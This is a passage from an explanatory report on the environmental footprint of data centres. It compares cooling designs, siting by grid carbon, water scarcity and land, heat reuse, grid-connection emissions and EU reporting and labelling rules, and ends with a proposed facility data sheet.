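The savings are tiny next to the emissions from running the computer. If Frontier drew an average of 20 megawatts from a grid that emits 200 grams per kilowatt-hour, its electricity use would cause about 245,000 tonnes of emissions over seven years. The study leaves out the water that evaporates from the cooling towers. Jadhav and colleagues suggest comparing cold plates with immersion next, and the method might show larger savings there.

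### What a fair comparison needs

Each design should deliver the same computing with the same reliability. A fixed set of computing jobs is a better functional unit than a megawatt of servers, because some of that megawatt may run fans or supply the extra power that hot chips draw. Floor area is an even worse unit. Hassel's immersion campus emits 13.5% more per square metre than the air-cooled one because the same servers occupy a smaller building.

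If better cooling lets chips run faster, the operator may need fewer of them, and the assessment should count the savings from making fewer servers. Lin and colleagues assume 5 tonnes per kilowatt for ordinary servers, so needing 5% fewer would save 250 tonnes per megawatt, more than the 155 tonnes Hassel found for the smaller building and its plant.

The comparison should also assume the same weather for each design, and the same kind of outdoor equipment unless the purpose is to compare towers with dry coolers. PUE and water use have to come from the same system at the same temperature. In the first example above, combining the evaporative site's PUE of 1.15 with the dry site's 0.1 litres would describe neither site.

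A fair comparison also runs air cooling at sensible settings. *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling* found that evaporative liquid cooling used 33 to 56% less cooling energy than air cooling at typical temperatures. When both systems ran warm enough to avoid chillers all year, the saving fell to between 22 and 35%.

Fan electricity needs to be counted the same way in every design. The easiest way to ensure this is to compare the total electricity each site uses to run the same computing jobs.

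Finally, the inventory should include the cooling plant, the building and any special fluids. A denser design saves concrete only if the operator puts up a smaller building. If the 20,000-square-metre air-cooled campus were filled as densely as Hassel's immersion campus, it would hold about 128 megawatts of servers instead of 50. Its total emissions would rise, even though its emissions per megawatt would fall. For immersion, the analyst also needs to know how much fluid the tanks hold, how much escapes each year and what harm the fluid does besides warming the climate.

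## How can sites be compared on the same basis?

To compare sites fairly, an analyst assumes the same servers running the same jobs at each one and counts what changes. Location affects most parts of the assessment:

| What depends on location | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Grid carbon intensity | Emissions from each kilowatt-hour |
| Climate | PUE, on-site water use and the type of cooling plant |
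| Water stress | The harm done by using each litre |
| Grid connection | New lines and substations |
| Ground conditions and building code | Concrete and steel in the foundations and frame |
| Local demand for heat | Whether waste heat can replace other heating |
| Land | What the site and its power supply displace |

Making a chip causes the same emissions wherever it is used. Google's figure for a TPU v6e is 583 kilograms, including shipping. At Google's average PUE, six years of electricity for the chip would add about 470 kilograms on a grid that emits 30 grams per kilowatt-hour, and about 6,300 kilograms on a grid that emits 400 grams.

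The grid usually matters far more than the climate. Wadenstein and Vanderbauwhede collected these figures from four scientific computing centres. The last column is the product of the other two.

| Centre | Grid carbon intensity (g/kWh) | PUE | Emissions (g per kWh of IT energy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Umeå, Sweden | 17 | 1.03 | 18 |
| Maribor, Slovenia | 231 | 1.13 | 261 |
| Long Island, United States | 369 | 1.35 | 498 |
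| Taipei, Taiwan | 642 | 1.62 | 1,040 |

The highest PUE is 1.6 times the lowest, while the dirtiest grid emits 38 times as much as the cleanest.

### What is a litre worth?

The harm done by consuming a litre of water depends on where the water comes from, whereas a tonne of CO2 does the same harm wherever it is emitted. The usual way to account for this is AWARE, short for "available water remaining". According to openLCA, a program for life cycle assessment, AWARE estimates the potential for water consumption in a given region to deprive other people or ecosystems of fresh water.

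Water remaining = (water available − human consumption − ecosystem needs) ÷ area

Scarcity factor = world average water remaining ÷ local water remaining

The world average is about 13.6 litres of water remaining per square metre per month. A wet basin with 27.2 litres remaining has a factor of 0.5, and a dry one with 0.68 litres has a factor of 20. A litre consumed in the dry basin therefore counts as much as 40 litres consumed in the wet one. The method limits factors to between 0.1 and 100, so the largest possible ratio between two basins is 1,000. Basins where people and ecosystems need more water than is available get the maximum factor of 100.

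Weighting can reverse a comparison. Suppose that for 1,000 kWh of IT energy, a site with cooling towers in the wet basin uses 1,800 litres of water and a site with dry coolers in the dry basin uses 100. The weighted figures are 900 and 2,000 litres, so the dry-basin site does more than twice the harm by this measure, even though it uses far less water.

The factors also vary by month, which matters because cooling towers use the most water in hot weather. If a basin has a factor of 30 for three summer months and 2 for the rest of the year, the simple average is 9, but a data centre that uses half its water in those three months should have a factor of 16.

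Regional averages can mislead too. A guide from openLCA (2018) explains that when an area covers several basins, the software weights each basin's factor by how much water people consume there. A factor for all of Texas therefore mostly reflects the places where Texans consume the most water, which may be far from the data centre. An analyst who knows the site should use the factor for its basin.

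The method works best for small water users. A factor describes the basin before the data centre opens, so it understates the harm if the site would take a large share of the remaining water.

### On-site and off-site water need separate weights

The power stations that supply a data centre may be hundreds of kilometres away in a different basin. Each kind of water therefore needs its own factor:

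Weighted water = IT energy × (WUE × site factor + PUE × off-site water per kWh × power stations' factor)

The table applies this to the evaporative and dry cooling designs compared earlier, for 1,000 kWh of IT energy. It assumes power stations consume 2 litres of water per kilowatt-hour.

| | Evaporative (litres) | Dry (litres) |
|---|---|---|
| No weighting | 4,100 | 2,700 |
| Site in the dry basin, power stations in the wet one | 37,150 | 3,300 |
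| Site in the wet basin, power stations in the dry one | 46,900 | 52,050 |

Dry cooling cuts the unweighted total by a third. If the data centre is in the dry basin, dry cooling cuts the weighted total by 91%. If the power stations are there instead, it raises the weighted total because it needs more electricity.

Applying the site's factor to all the water would be a mistake. In the second row, it would raise the dry design's total from 3,300 litres to 54,000.

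Off-site water is usually too large to leave out. Xiao, Fuso Nerini and colleagues estimate in *Environmental impact and net-zero pathways for sustainable artificial intelligence servers* (2025) that it makes up 71% of the water footprint of American AI servers. Off-site water is also harder to weight than on-site water, because the analyst needs to know how much water each power station consumes and in which basin.

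### Are American data centres on dirtier grids?

In *Assessing the Carbon Emissions of United States Hyperscale Data Centers*, Guidi, Dominici and colleagues (2026) studied 403 hyperscale data centres, the very large sites that serve the big cloud companies, and found that they used much dirtier electricity than the United States as a whole. That finding may no longer hold, because the emissions estimate has since fallen by half.

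| Version | Emissions (million tonnes of CO2) | Carbon intensity (g/kWh) | Compared with the US average |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 draft | over 52 | about 560 | 52% higher |
| June 2026 preprint | 37–54, central estimate 45 | 545 | 48% higher |
| November 2026, published | 25.7 | about 313 | about 15% lower |

The November emissions come from EconoTimes' *Study Ties U.S. Data Centers to 25.7 Million Metric Tons of CO2* (2026), which also reports electricity use of 82 TWh. Dividing the emissions by the electricity use gives 313 grams per kilowatt-hour. The last comparison uses the June preprint's national average of 370 grams, which the published paper may have revised.

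The electricity estimate barely depends on location. The June version, *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers*, assumes that the sites, which average 39.9 megawatts of capacity, draw 58% of their capacity, for a total of 82 TWh a year. Varying that share from 48% to 70% gives 68 to 99 TWh, and this alone accounts for the emissions range of 37 to 54 million tonnes.

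To estimate emissions, the team assigned each site to its balancing authority, an area where one operator matches electricity supply with demand. They assumed that every power station in the area supplies the data centres in proportion to its total output, so a station that generates 10% of the area's electricity was counted as supplying 10% of the data centres' power.

The November total looks more believable than the earlier ones. In the June version, gas supplied 38% of the data centres' electricity, coal supplied 15%, and nearly all the rest came from nuclear and renewables. For the average to be 545 grams per kilowatt-hour, the fossil plants would have to emit about 1,010 grams, roughly what coal plants emit, even though most of their output came from gas. The November total implies that the fossil plants emit about 580 grams, which is reasonable for that mixture.

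The June version also attributed about 90% of the data centres' electricity use to grids with a carbon intensity above the national average. If that were true, the overall average would be at least 333 grams, so this claim also conflicts with the November total.

The ranking of states may have changed too. Oregon, which has a lot of hydropower, ranked second for emissions in June, after Virginia. Focal News' *Harvard-led study finds largest U.S. data centers emit as much carbon* (2026) reports that Virginia, Iowa and Ohio account for about half of the published total, but doesn't name Oregon.

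Even with correct totals, this method can't be used to choose between sites on the same grid. The June version gives Virginia, Ohio and Illinois the same 535 grams because it places their data centres in one balancing authority, PJM. The method also covers only emissions from generating electricity, so it can't show whether a site needs a new power line or has enough water.

### How much could better siting save?

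Xiao and colleagues looked at where companies might put new AI servers in the United States between 2024 and 2030. They modelled PUE and WUE from each state's climate, and used a model of the American power system to project carbon and water per kilowatt-hour in each part of the grid. They compared today's pattern of data centres with one that uses only the best 25% of locations and another that uses only the worst 25%.

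| What changes | Carbon, best and worst case | Water, best and worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Location | −49% to +90% | −52% to +354% |
| Cooling and server efficiency | −11% to +12% | −32% to +36% |
| Cost of renewable power | −15% to +20% | −2.5% to +2% |

Location has by far the largest effect on a data centre's carbon and water footprints. Choosing sites only for low water use reduced both footprints, but choosing them only for low carbon increased water use because it favoured the West Coast and New England, where hydropower raises the water footprint.

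The study's water results probably depend heavily on how it counts evaporation from reservoirs. The figure for American hydropower can be 84 litres per kilowatt-hour under one method and 4.3 under another, and the West Coast might look much better with the lower figure.

Xiao and colleagues recommend Texas, Montana, Nebraska and South Dakota, citing plentiful renewable energy and low water scarcity. Montana is an odd choice on those grounds, because they also list it among the ten states with the most severe water scarcity and leave it out of the ten with the most renewable potential. However, its projected carbon and water per kilowatt-hour are low. Because a state can have low water use per kilowatt-hour and still be short of water, comparisons need to treat litres and scarcity separately.

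A site's carbon intensity depends heavily on the year chosen. The June preprint by Guidi and colleagues gave Nebraska's data centres a figure of 740 grams per kilowatt-hour, one of the highest in the country. That figure, which is probably too high, is for the present grid, whereas the siting study averages projections up to 2030. The study's middle scenario works out at about 154 grams per kilowatt-hour for the whole country, less than half the present average. The projections include the clean energy incentives of the Inflation Reduction Act, many of which Congress cut back in 2025.

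The best locations may not have enough capacity for all the data centres. Texas might have to supply another 74 to 178 TWh a year for AI servers, compared with the 139 TWh that all its renewable plants generate now, and its power lines are already congested. Montana, Nebraska and South Dakota have few data centres and might need better internet connections. Xiao and colleagues therefore treat the 49% saving as very hard to achieve.

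### Carbon, water and land by country

In a United Nations University report, *Environmental Cost of AI's Energy Use*, Aczel, Chamanara and colleagues (2026) add land to the comparison. They estimate that the world's data centres used 448 TWh of electricity in 2025, and that generating it caused 189 million tonnes of emissions, used 4.5 trillion litres of water and took up 6,900 square kilometres of land. Per kilowatt-hour, that is about 422 grams of emissions, 10 litres of water and 154 square centimetres of land. These figures cover only the electricity supply, not the water used for cooling at the data centres.

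The three footprints often move in different directions. The table compares each country or territory's electricity with the global average.

| | Carbon | Water | Land |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 77% lower | 191% higher | nearly three times |
| Sweden | about 90% lower | about 110% higher | two to four times |
| United States | 18% lower | 43–66% lower | a small fraction |
| Hong Kong | 43% higher | 43–66% lower | a small fraction |

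Sweden looks excellent for carbon but poor for water and land, while Hong Kong is the reverse. Switching from coal to bioenergy is an extreme case of the same trade-off. On average, it cuts carbon by 72% but uses over 30 times as much water and 100 times as much land.

The report's calculations drew criticism within days. Glismann (2026), in *Gut gemeint, schlecht gerechnet* ("well meant, badly calculated"), collected comments from researchers whom the Science Media Center Germany had asked to assess it:

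- David Kappel of Bielefeld University objected to energy mix data from 2015. He also noted that the report hardly discusses solar power, which does well on most of its measures and has grown quickly since then.
- Martina Flörke, a hydrologist at Ruhr University Bochum, could not tell where the data behind the water footprint came from.
- Petra Döll of Goethe University Frankfurt and Thorsten Wagener of the University of Potsdam said that the report doesn't separate water withdrawn from water consumed.

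Old data would matter most for countries whose grids have changed quickly. The complaint about old data probably concerns the footprint factors, because the report's chart of global electricity supply uses 2025 data. Failing to distinguish water withdrawal from consumption is a more serious problem for comparing sites, because the two can differ greatly at power stations.

Aczel and colleagues also project emissions of 399 million tonnes from 945 TWh in 2030. That is again 422 grams per kilowatt-hour, so they assume the world's electricity gets no cleaner in five years. If carbon intensity kept falling by 2.5% a year, the total would be about 350 million tonnes.

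The report compares its water totals with the basic needs of people in Sub-Saharan Africa. Wagener suggested comparing data centres with other industrial users in the places where they consume the water. Weighting water use by scarcity would also help, because Brazil's high water use per kilowatt-hour does less harm in a wet basin than in a dry one.

### Can a higher PUE mean lower emissions?

The computing centre at Umeå University in northern Sweden has a PUE of 1.03 because it gets its cooling from a district cooling network. Wadenstein and Vanderbauwhede modelled the effect of installing a large heat pump to warm the campus with the centre's waste heat. PUE would rise to 1.33, which would make the centre look much less efficient.

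For each kilowatt of electricity, the heat pump would take 2 kilowatts of heat from the servers and deliver 3 kilowatts to the buildings. Each kilowatt-hour of server heat would therefore replace 1.5 kWh of district heating, which emits 65 grams per kilowatt-hour. The campus needs heat for about half the year, so the credit is:

65 × 1.5 ÷ 2 = 48.75 grams per kWh of server heat

The paper misprints 3/2 as 2/3, but its result of 48.75 is correct. Wadenstein and Vanderbauwhede rounded the credit down to 40 grams because the design was only a rough sketch. The table shows how the result depends on the credit, and omits the small emissions from district cooling.

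| Case | Emissions (g per kWh of IT energy) |
|---|---|
| No heat pump | 17.5 |
| Heat pump, no credit | 22.6 |
| Heat pump, credit of 20 g | 2.6 |
| Heat pump, credit of 40 g | −17.4 |
| Heat pump, credit of 48.75 g | −26.1 |

The heat pump's electricity use adds only 5.1 grams of emissions, so the pump would be worthwhile even if the true credit were about a tenth of the calculated one.

However, the credit could be close to zero. Umeå's district heating comes mainly from burning waste and wood. If the incinerator has to burn the same waste anyway, using less of its heat saves almost nothing. But if the heat pump replaces wood or oil on the coldest days, the saving could be larger than average, so the analyst has to find out which fuel the heating company would stop burning.

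The grid matters as well. The heat pump uses an extra 0.30 kWh for each kilowatt-hour of IT energy, so a credit of 40 grams covers the extra emissions only on grids below about 133 grams per kilowatt-hour. At 400 grams, the heat pump would add 120 grams to save 40. (The emissions from extra demand may also differ from the grid's average.)

In the model, the centre's total emissions over 20 years come close to zero if it replaces its servers every ten years and doesn't expand. This is probably somewhat optimistic, because the printed equation raises the credit for heat delivered to the campus from 40 to 53 grams by multiplying it by PUE, even though that heat already includes the heat pump's electricity. The university also can't count the saving for both its computing centre and its heating.

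### Two sites, with and without a new line

Suppose two sites have the same servers. The clean site has a PUE of 1.1 and grid emissions of 30 grams per kilowatt-hour, but needs a new 30-kilometre line and a substation. The connected site has a PUE of 1.3 and grid emissions of 400 grams per kilowatt-hour, and can use an existing connection. Construction adds 14 grams per kilowatt-hour of IT energy at both sites, the figure for Lin and colleagues' 1-megawatt model at full load over 15 years. Emissions from the line and substation are taken from the earlier estimate for a 200-megawatt data centre over 40 years.

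| Grams per kWh of IT energy | Clean site | Connected site |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 33 | 520 |
| Construction | 14 | 14 |
| New line and substation | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 49 | 534 |

Infrastructure makes up a third of the clean site's total and 3% of the other's, but it could not realistically change the ranking. Adding the same 14 grams to both sites reduces the ratio between their totals from about 16 to 11 and leaves their order the same. The connected site would have the lower total only if the new line were more than 10,000 kilometres long.

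The result is much closer if both grids emit 30 grams. The connected site's electricity then causes 39 grams, only 6 more than the clean site's, and quite ordinary differences in infrastructure can reverse the order:

| Case, with both grids at 30 g/kWh | Site with the new line (g) | Connected site (g) |
|---|---|---|
| 30-kilometre line | 49 | 53 |
| 300-kilometre line | 61 | 53 |
| 30-kilometre line, site half empty | 64 | 53 |
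| 30-kilometre line, connected site reuses an existing building | 49 | 39 |

The half-empty case doubles the emissions per kilowatt-hour from both construction and the connection. The last case leaves out the existing building's original emissions and assumes that its power and cooling equipment doesn't need replacing.

Foundations rarely change how sites compare. Even if soft ground or an earthquake code doubled the emissions from the building shell, this would add only about 2 grams. That could matter when comparing two sites on the same clean grid, but would hardly matter in other comparisons.

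An analyst can generally rank sites by PUE × grid carbon intensity when the gap between them on this measure is much larger than any plausible difference in infrastructure. A gap of 100 grams per kWh is usually large enough. If the gap is under about 20 grams, the analyst also needs to estimate each site's construction, connection and expected load.

### Why carbon, water and land should stay separate

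Suppose the clean site in the first comparison gets its power mostly from hydropower reservoirs that consume 10 litres of water per kilowatt-hour, while the other site's power stations consume 2. Leaving aside on-site water, the clean site saves 485 grams of CO2 per kilowatt-hour of IT energy but uses 8.4 litres more water. It is the better choice unless saving a litre of water matters more than avoiding about 58 grams of CO2.

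That exchange rate is a value judgement, and someone who farms downstream of the reservoir may set it differently from the data centre's owner. A single score has to include such a rate, and readers can't tell whether they agree with it unless the analyst publishes it. Publishing the separate results and the 58-gram threshold lets readers apply their own rate.

Scarcity weighting can remove the conflict. If the reservoirs are in a basin with a scarcity factor of 0.5 and the other power stations are in one with a factor of 5, the weighted figures are 5.5 litres for the clean site and 13 litres for the other, so the clean site is better on both measures. If the factors are swapped, the threshold drops from 58 grams to about 9 grams per weighted litre.

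Land use is even harder to combine with carbon and water. A reservoir floods the land it takes up, but farmers can graze animals between wind turbines, so two sites with the same footprint in square metres can have very different effects. To include land in a single score, an analyst would have to weight different kinds of land use against each other, then weight the total against carbon and water.

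## What do standards and reporting rules require?

Few operators publish the data needed to compare sites in this way. As of late 2026, European law requires operators to measure energy, water and reused heat, but none of the main rules written for data centres requires them to count concrete, steel, or power and cooling equipment. Voluntary methods do cover these materials and equipment.

### The ratios that Europe made compulsory

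The international standards ISO/IEC 30134 and their European counterparts, EN 50600-4, define PUE, WUE and several similar ratios, all of which describe a facility that is already running. The renewable energy factor is the share of a site's energy that comes from renewable sources, and the energy reuse factor is the share that leaves as useful heat. Carbon usage effectiveness divides the emissions from a site's energy use by the energy its IT equipment uses.

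These standards are voluntary until a law refers to them, as the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) does. It applies to data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT equipment. By 15 May each year, operators must report their figures for the previous calendar year to a European database, mostly using the EN 50600-4 measurement methods.

They also report floor area, opening date, spare power and cooling equipment, and types of refrigerant. An analyst could use these to roughly estimate embodied emissions. But the regulation doesn't require data on how much refrigerant the site holds, what the building contains or what happens to old equipment.

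The regulation treats each site's figures as commercially confidential and allows only national and EU totals and averages to be made public. These averages can overstate PUE because they weight each site by its total energy use. For example, if two sites each deliver 100 GWh to IT equipment, with PUEs of 1.2 and 1.8, they use 300 GWh in total, so their combined PUE is 1.5. The official method gives 1.56 because the less efficient site uses more energy and therefore gets more weight.

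Only half of the roughly 770 data centres covered had reported this year, according to a Commission official cited in *EU's new data center rating has a green certificate loophole* (Mereu, 2026).

### An energy label for data centres

On 21 September 2026 the European Commission adopted a second regulation, the *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026), and the European Parliament and Council then had two months to scrutinise it. The regulation gives each reporting site a label with grades from A to G. According to CircleID's *EU Sets Sustainability Labels for Larger Data Centers*, an A requires a PUE of 1.15 or lower, or a WUE of 0.1 litres per kilowatt-hour or lower. A PUE above 1.9 or a WUE above 1.0 gets a G. The database should produce the first labels by 15 August 2027.

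A site with Google's average PUE of 1.09 and WUE of 1.15 litres per kilowatt-hour would get an A for energy and a G for water. Microsoft had lobbied for a more lenient water scale, with the best grade below 0.3 litres and the worst above 2.0, which would put the same site in the middle.

Industry groups object that the grades ignore climate. In *EU's First-Ever Data Centre Rating Scheme Overlooks Engineering And Geographic Realities*, a press release for the trade association CCIA Europe, Peters (2026) complains that sites in Finland and southern Spain face the same criteria, and warns that operators seeking a better water grade may choose cooling that uses more electricity. Both points are fair. A document that comes with every label will explain the effects of climate and water stress, but it won't change the grades.

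A data centre's rating also depends on how PUE is defined. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Delegated Act supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026), a draft from March, excludes from PUE the electricity for heat pumps that upgrade waste heat for other users. Under that rule, the proposed heat pump at Umeå would leave the computing centre's PUE at about 1.03 instead of raising it to 1.33, so the centre would keep its A rating.

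The same draft matched renewable energy certificates to consumption in 15-minute periods, where such certificates were available. Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* describes a later draft, from July, that dropped time-matching for the basic certificate indicator and added a separate indicator for nuclear power. Mereu criticises the adopted scheme for still accepting annual matching.

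The label is a weak source for an LCA because the March draft shows a site's PUE class and size category but not the underlying values. The "large" category covers sites from 2 to 10 megawatts. If construction emissions per megawatt matched the 1,320 tonnes at Data4's site near Paris, the total for a site in this category could be anywhere from 2,600 to 13,200 tonnes. The next category, which includes every large AI campus, covers sites above 10 megawatts and has no upper limit.

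### Rules for models and carbon accounts

The EU AI Act applies to models rather than facilities. Its Annex XI requires developers of general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, to document their models' energy consumption. Developers who don't know the figure can estimate it from the computing resources they used. Developers give the documentation to regulators on request. Most open-source models are exempt.

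The annex doesn't specifically require developers to disclose where a model was trained, and data centre reports don't list the models that ran at each site. A regulator with both documents would therefore struggle to connect a model to a building. Mistral AI suggests going beyond these rules by requiring developers to publish the impacts of training a model and of using it, including water and material use.

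The GHG Protocol's revision of Scope 2 concerns which emission factors companies apply to purchased electricity. It could change reported operational emissions a great deal, but emissions from constructing buildings and manufacturing servers stay in Scope 3.

Three voluntary methods come closer to a full LCA:

- ITU-T L.1410 applies the ISO method to information technology goods, networks and services. It is a formal Recommendation, unlike the 2021 focus group report from the ITU, which is only informative.
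- France's environment agency, ADEME, publishes product category rules for data centre hosting and cloud services. Such rules fix the functional unit and boundary for one type of product, so that different companies' assessments are comparable.
- The Green Software Foundation's Software Carbon Intensity for AI gives a rate per unit of service, such as a query: (energy × grid carbon intensity + embodied emissions of hardware) ÷ number of units.

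The table compares what each rule or method covers.

| Rule or method | Status | Operational ratios | Embodied: IT equipment | Embodied: building and plant | Grid | End of life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 30134 and EN 50600-4 | Voluntary unless a law cites them | Yes | No | No | Renewable share, carbon from energy | No |
| EU Regulation 2024/1364 | Binding from 500 kW | Yes | No | No | Energy sources, services to the grid | No |
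| EU rating scheme | Binding for the same sites | PUE and WUE grades | No | No | Energy sources, services to the grid | No |
| EU AI Act | Binding for most general-purpose models | No, only the model's energy | No | No | No | No |
| GHG Protocol Scope 2 | Voluntary, though some laws rely on it | No | No | No | Emission factors | No |
| ITU-T L.1410 | Voluntary | Electricity use, including support equipment | Yes | Yes | Electricity supply | Yes |
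| French product category rules | Voluntary | Energy and water use | Yes | Yes | Electricity supply | Yes |
| Software Carbon Intensity for AI | Voluntary | Energy, including cooling | Yes | Structure optional | Carbon intensity | IT hardware |

### What operators measure and what an LCA needs

Of the standards and rules compared here, only the voluntary methods cover the building. A European operator can therefore comply fully with the data centre rules and still lack the data for most stages of a building assessment, because the rules cover little beyond the site's energy and water.

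The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/… supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026), the March draft of the main text, explains that the label uses only data that operators already report, to avoid burdening them further. The 2024 regulation did not require operators to report materials, so the label couldn't include them.

General building rules go further. London's planning policy requires whole-life carbon calculations for large developments. From 2028, the EU's recast directive on the energy performance of buildings requires disclosure of the life-cycle global warming potential of new buildings over 1,000 square metres. The Commission's draft confirms that the directive's energy certificates apply to buildings that house data centres. It is less certain how much of the power and cooling plant these assessments will include.

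The emissions in this gap are large. Euronews' *EU wants more data centres but won't force new green commitments* (2026) reports on a leaked draft of a voluntary agreement to speed up construction, as the EU tries to triple its data centre capacity within five to seven years. EU data centres used 68 TWh in 2024, which is an average IT load of about 4.9 gigawatts at the Commission's estimated average PUE of 1.6. Tripling capacity would add twice that load. At the emissions per megawatt of Data4's site, the expansion would emit nearly 13 million tonnes before the new halls opened. The true figure would be higher, since halls rarely run at full capacity.

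The next round of rules may not change this. The Commission plans to propose minimum performance standards in the second quarter of 2027, according to ManagEnergy's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026). The thresholds Mereu lists cover PUE, WUE and renewable energy. A later review of the label could add "additional sustainability and environmental aspects", according to a summary of the draft by the Irish law firm Philip Lee. That review is probably the earliest chance to include embodied carbon.

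### Why don't operators disclose more?

Commercial secrecy is the most common objection. DLA Piper's *EU Commission proposes new data centre sustainability rating label* describes confidentiality as the most notable difficulty with the existing reports. Hourly electricity data could show a competitor when a company trains a model, and an equipment list could reveal how much spare capacity the company has. It's harder to see what a competitor would gain from knowing how much concrete is in a finished building. The Sustainable Digital Infrastructure Alliance (SDIA) wants detailed environmental data to be public and indicators to cover resource inputs.

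In a colocation data centre, the landlord runs the building, power and cooling, while the tenants own the servers, so the data is split between them. The 2024 regulation allowed landlords to report partial figures for computing capacity for two reporting periods, and it lets them collect tenants' data anonymously. There is no similar arrangement for landlords to give tenants construction data, so a tenant that wants to include the building in its assessment has to ask for the data in the lease.

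Operators may also lack the data. Few makers of switchgear, chillers and power supplies publish environmental product declarations, which is partly why two inventories could differ fivefold on chillers. EUDCA notes that big operators repeat one reference design in many countries, so the same building can appear more carbon-intensive in one country only because the local data are incomplete. The industry also hasn't agreed on a common database for the results.

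EUDCA says that the industry is in a hurry and that assessments become a lower priority. It also cites an estimate that operations cause 95% of a data centre's annual carbon emissions. In its *Position paper on rating and reporting scheme for data centres* (2026), the technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE calls performance standards premature and asks for a phased approach.

The operators have a good case on an ordinary grid. Grade D in the March draft covers PUEs from 1.35 to 1.5. At a grid carbon intensity of 366 grams per kilowatt-hour, the two ends of that range differ by 55 grams per kilowatt-hour of IT energy. In Lin and colleagues' model, all the facility infrastructure accounts for 10 to 21 grams. Publishing the exact PUE would therefore improve most estimates more than measuring the steel used in the facility.

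On a grid at 30 grams, the range within grade D is only 4.5 grams, so construction becomes the larger source of uncertainty. The proposed standards would also require 100% renewable energy by 2030. If operators meet that requirement with certificates, their reported market-based emissions from electricity would fall to roughly zero, and embodied emissions would make up nearly all of the market-based total.

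Recording materials also costs much less than a full LCA. Contractors already price a building from a list of quantities, and the operator needs to collect that list only once, ideally at completion, when it describes what the builders actually installed.

### A minimum data sheet for one facility

The data sheet below has enough information for an outside analyst to calculate a facility's footprint and change the assumptions. The example is a hypothetical 10-megawatt site, with concrete and steel scaled up from Data4's site.

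| Entry | Example | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| IT capacity and average IT load | 10 MW and 6 MW | Capacity determines how much plant the site needs. Load determines how many kilowatt-hours share its emissions. |
| Hourly energy, for the whole site and for IT equipment | 8,760 pairs of readings a year, with meter positions | Analysts can match use to the grid's hourly emissions and see how PUE changes with weather and load. |
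| Hourly water, taken in and returned, with its source | 8,760 pairs of readings a year, from the public supply | This separates withdrawal from consumption and shows how much the site uses in dry months. |
| Main materials | 25,000 tonnes of concrete, 1,000 of steel, plus copper and aluminium | Tonnages stay valid when someone corrects an emission factor, and they also allow estimates of mineral depletion. |
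| Power and cooling plant | Number, rating and weight of each type of unit; refrigerant and insulating gas held and topped up | Plant can cause more than half of construction emissions. Top-ups show actual leaks. |
| Lifetimes | Expected life of each part, with actual installation and removal dates | Dates reveal early scrapping, which a standard 20-year assumption hides. |
| Allocation rule | By reserved power, with unsold capacity listed separately | Readers can apply another rule and check that the shares add up to the whole building. |
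| Grid works | 5 km of new line and a substation, with their ratings and the site's share | The connection is easy to omit, or to count twice when several customers use it. |
| Uncertainty | Construction: 13,200 tonnes, plus or minus 30%, with sources | Readers can tell whether a difference between two sites is larger than the likely error. |

With these entries, construction comes to 12.6 grams per kilowatt-hour of IT energy over 20 years, with an uncertainty range of 9 to 16 grams. An analyst who knew only the capacity and assumed full load would get 7.5 grams.

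Server lifetimes also matter, and server owners could fill in a shorter sheet of the same kind. For the Kuma cluster, Richart and colleagues found that cutting the service life from six years to four raises embodied emissions from 2.1 to 3.1 grams per second.

The hourly readings are the most sensitive entries. An operator could show them to an auditor and publish only monthly totals and an average carbon intensity weighted by hourly use. Outside checks would also make declared PUEs easier to trust. The Commission's March draft has a field for third-party certification of the reported data. An auditor checking the meters could also check the list of materials.
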